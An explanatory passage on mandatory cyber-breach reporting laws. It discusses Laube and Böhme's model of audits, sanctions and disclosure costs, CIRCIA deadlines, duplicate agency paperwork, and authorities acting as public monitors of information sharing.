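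Higher sanctions let the authority audit less often, but an audit cannot show whether a firm hid a breach or never noticed it. When the authority audits just enough to make firms report, an honest firm that misses a fifth of its breaches loses an average of 0.8 per breach, whatever the sanction. It faces a bill of 8 for one in two missed breaches if the sanction is 4, and a bill of 40 for one in ten if the sanction is 36. A small firm may be unable to pay the larger bill.

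Such a law lowers total costs only under certain conditions. The table shows the results of the model's equations for a breach that costs 100, a sanction of 100, and just enough audits to make firms report. Each row after the first changes one condition.

| Chance that a breach spreads | Spread prevented by the authority's advice | Cost of disclosure | Each firm's total cost without the law | With the law |
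|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 20 | 87 | 79 |
| 20% | 80% | 20 | 75 | 77 |
| 60% | 16% | 20 | 87 | 90 |
| 60% | 80% | 100 | 87 | 97 |

The law has a net benefit only in the first row, where breaches spread easily, disclosure costs are low and the authority gives good advice. If breaches rarely spread, the advice can prevent few further breaches. Laube and Böhme add the condition that few breaches go undetected, and they warn that nobody has good evidence of how useful an authority's advice is.

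In all four rows the law makes firms safer. In the first, the chance of a breach falls from 61 to 31 per cent, because firms get advice and also spend more on security. Costs rise in the other rows because firms pay more for that safety than it saves them. But the model leaves out the losses of customers whose data is stolen, and it includes sanctions as a cost to society even though the government can spend the money. Both choices make the law look worse than it is, although the model also leaves out the cost of the audits, which makes the law look better.

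In a companion paper, *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (2015), Laube and Böhme find that a legal duty to report breaches may also lead firms to spend too much on detecting them and too little on preventing them.

### Late and trivial reports

In the model, a report is either truthful or missing, but a real firm can obey the law by sending as little as possible. Suppose two banks meet a duty to share with each other by sending reports that take 0.5 of effort to prepare and are worth 1 to the recipient. Each bank gets 0.5, compared with 0 when both withhold and 6 when both share fully. If sorting through such a report takes more than 0.5 of staff time, the banks would be better off without the law. Laube and Böhme note that firms have over-reported under other notification laws, which can make the information less useful, but they leave this for later work.

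Deadlines also do not guarantee that reports arrive in time to be useful. The average large phishing campaign lasts 21 hours, so a firm could comply with a 72-hour rule by reporting it to CISA on the third day, but by then only information about the attackers' methods would still be useful.

*Cybersecurity reporting mandates could make us more vulnerable, not less*, an opinion piece reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, argues that penalties encourage firms to ignore attacks or to classify them as something they need not report. In Laube and Böhme's model, ignoring a breach does not help, because audits lead to penalties for firms that missed a breach as well as for those that concealed one. But under CIRCIA, the 72-hour reporting period begins only when a firm reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, so a firm that avoids looking for incidents may never be required to report them.

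Duplicate paperwork makes disclosure more burdensome. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, cites a US government count of 22 federal agencies that require incident reports, of which only three accept another agency's form. He argues that governments should decide what they will do with a report and set its deadline and contents accordingly. Warning other firms requires a few indicators within hours, while analysts studying trends can wait for a complete account.

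### Reports to an authority as a public signal

Compulsory reports could still help voluntary sharing, even if they arrive too late to stop an attack. When a bank reports a breach to an authority, the authority learns that the bank had something to share. By telling all members which firms had withheld a breach from them, the authority could act as the public monitor that makes punishment credible.

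The Congressional Research Service describes reporting under CIRCIA as occasional and one-way, from industry to government, so the agency would have to start sending information back to firms. A firm that hides a breach from its peers may also hide it from the agency, in which case that information would be only as reliable as the audits used to check firms' reports.

Naming firms also makes them less willing to report, because telling members that a bank withheld a breach reveals that it had one. If this doubles the cost of disclosure from 4 to 8, then with a sanction of 36 the authority must audit 18 per cent of silent firms instead of 10. The authority could avoid this by announcing only how many firms had withheld a breach, but members would not know whom to punish.
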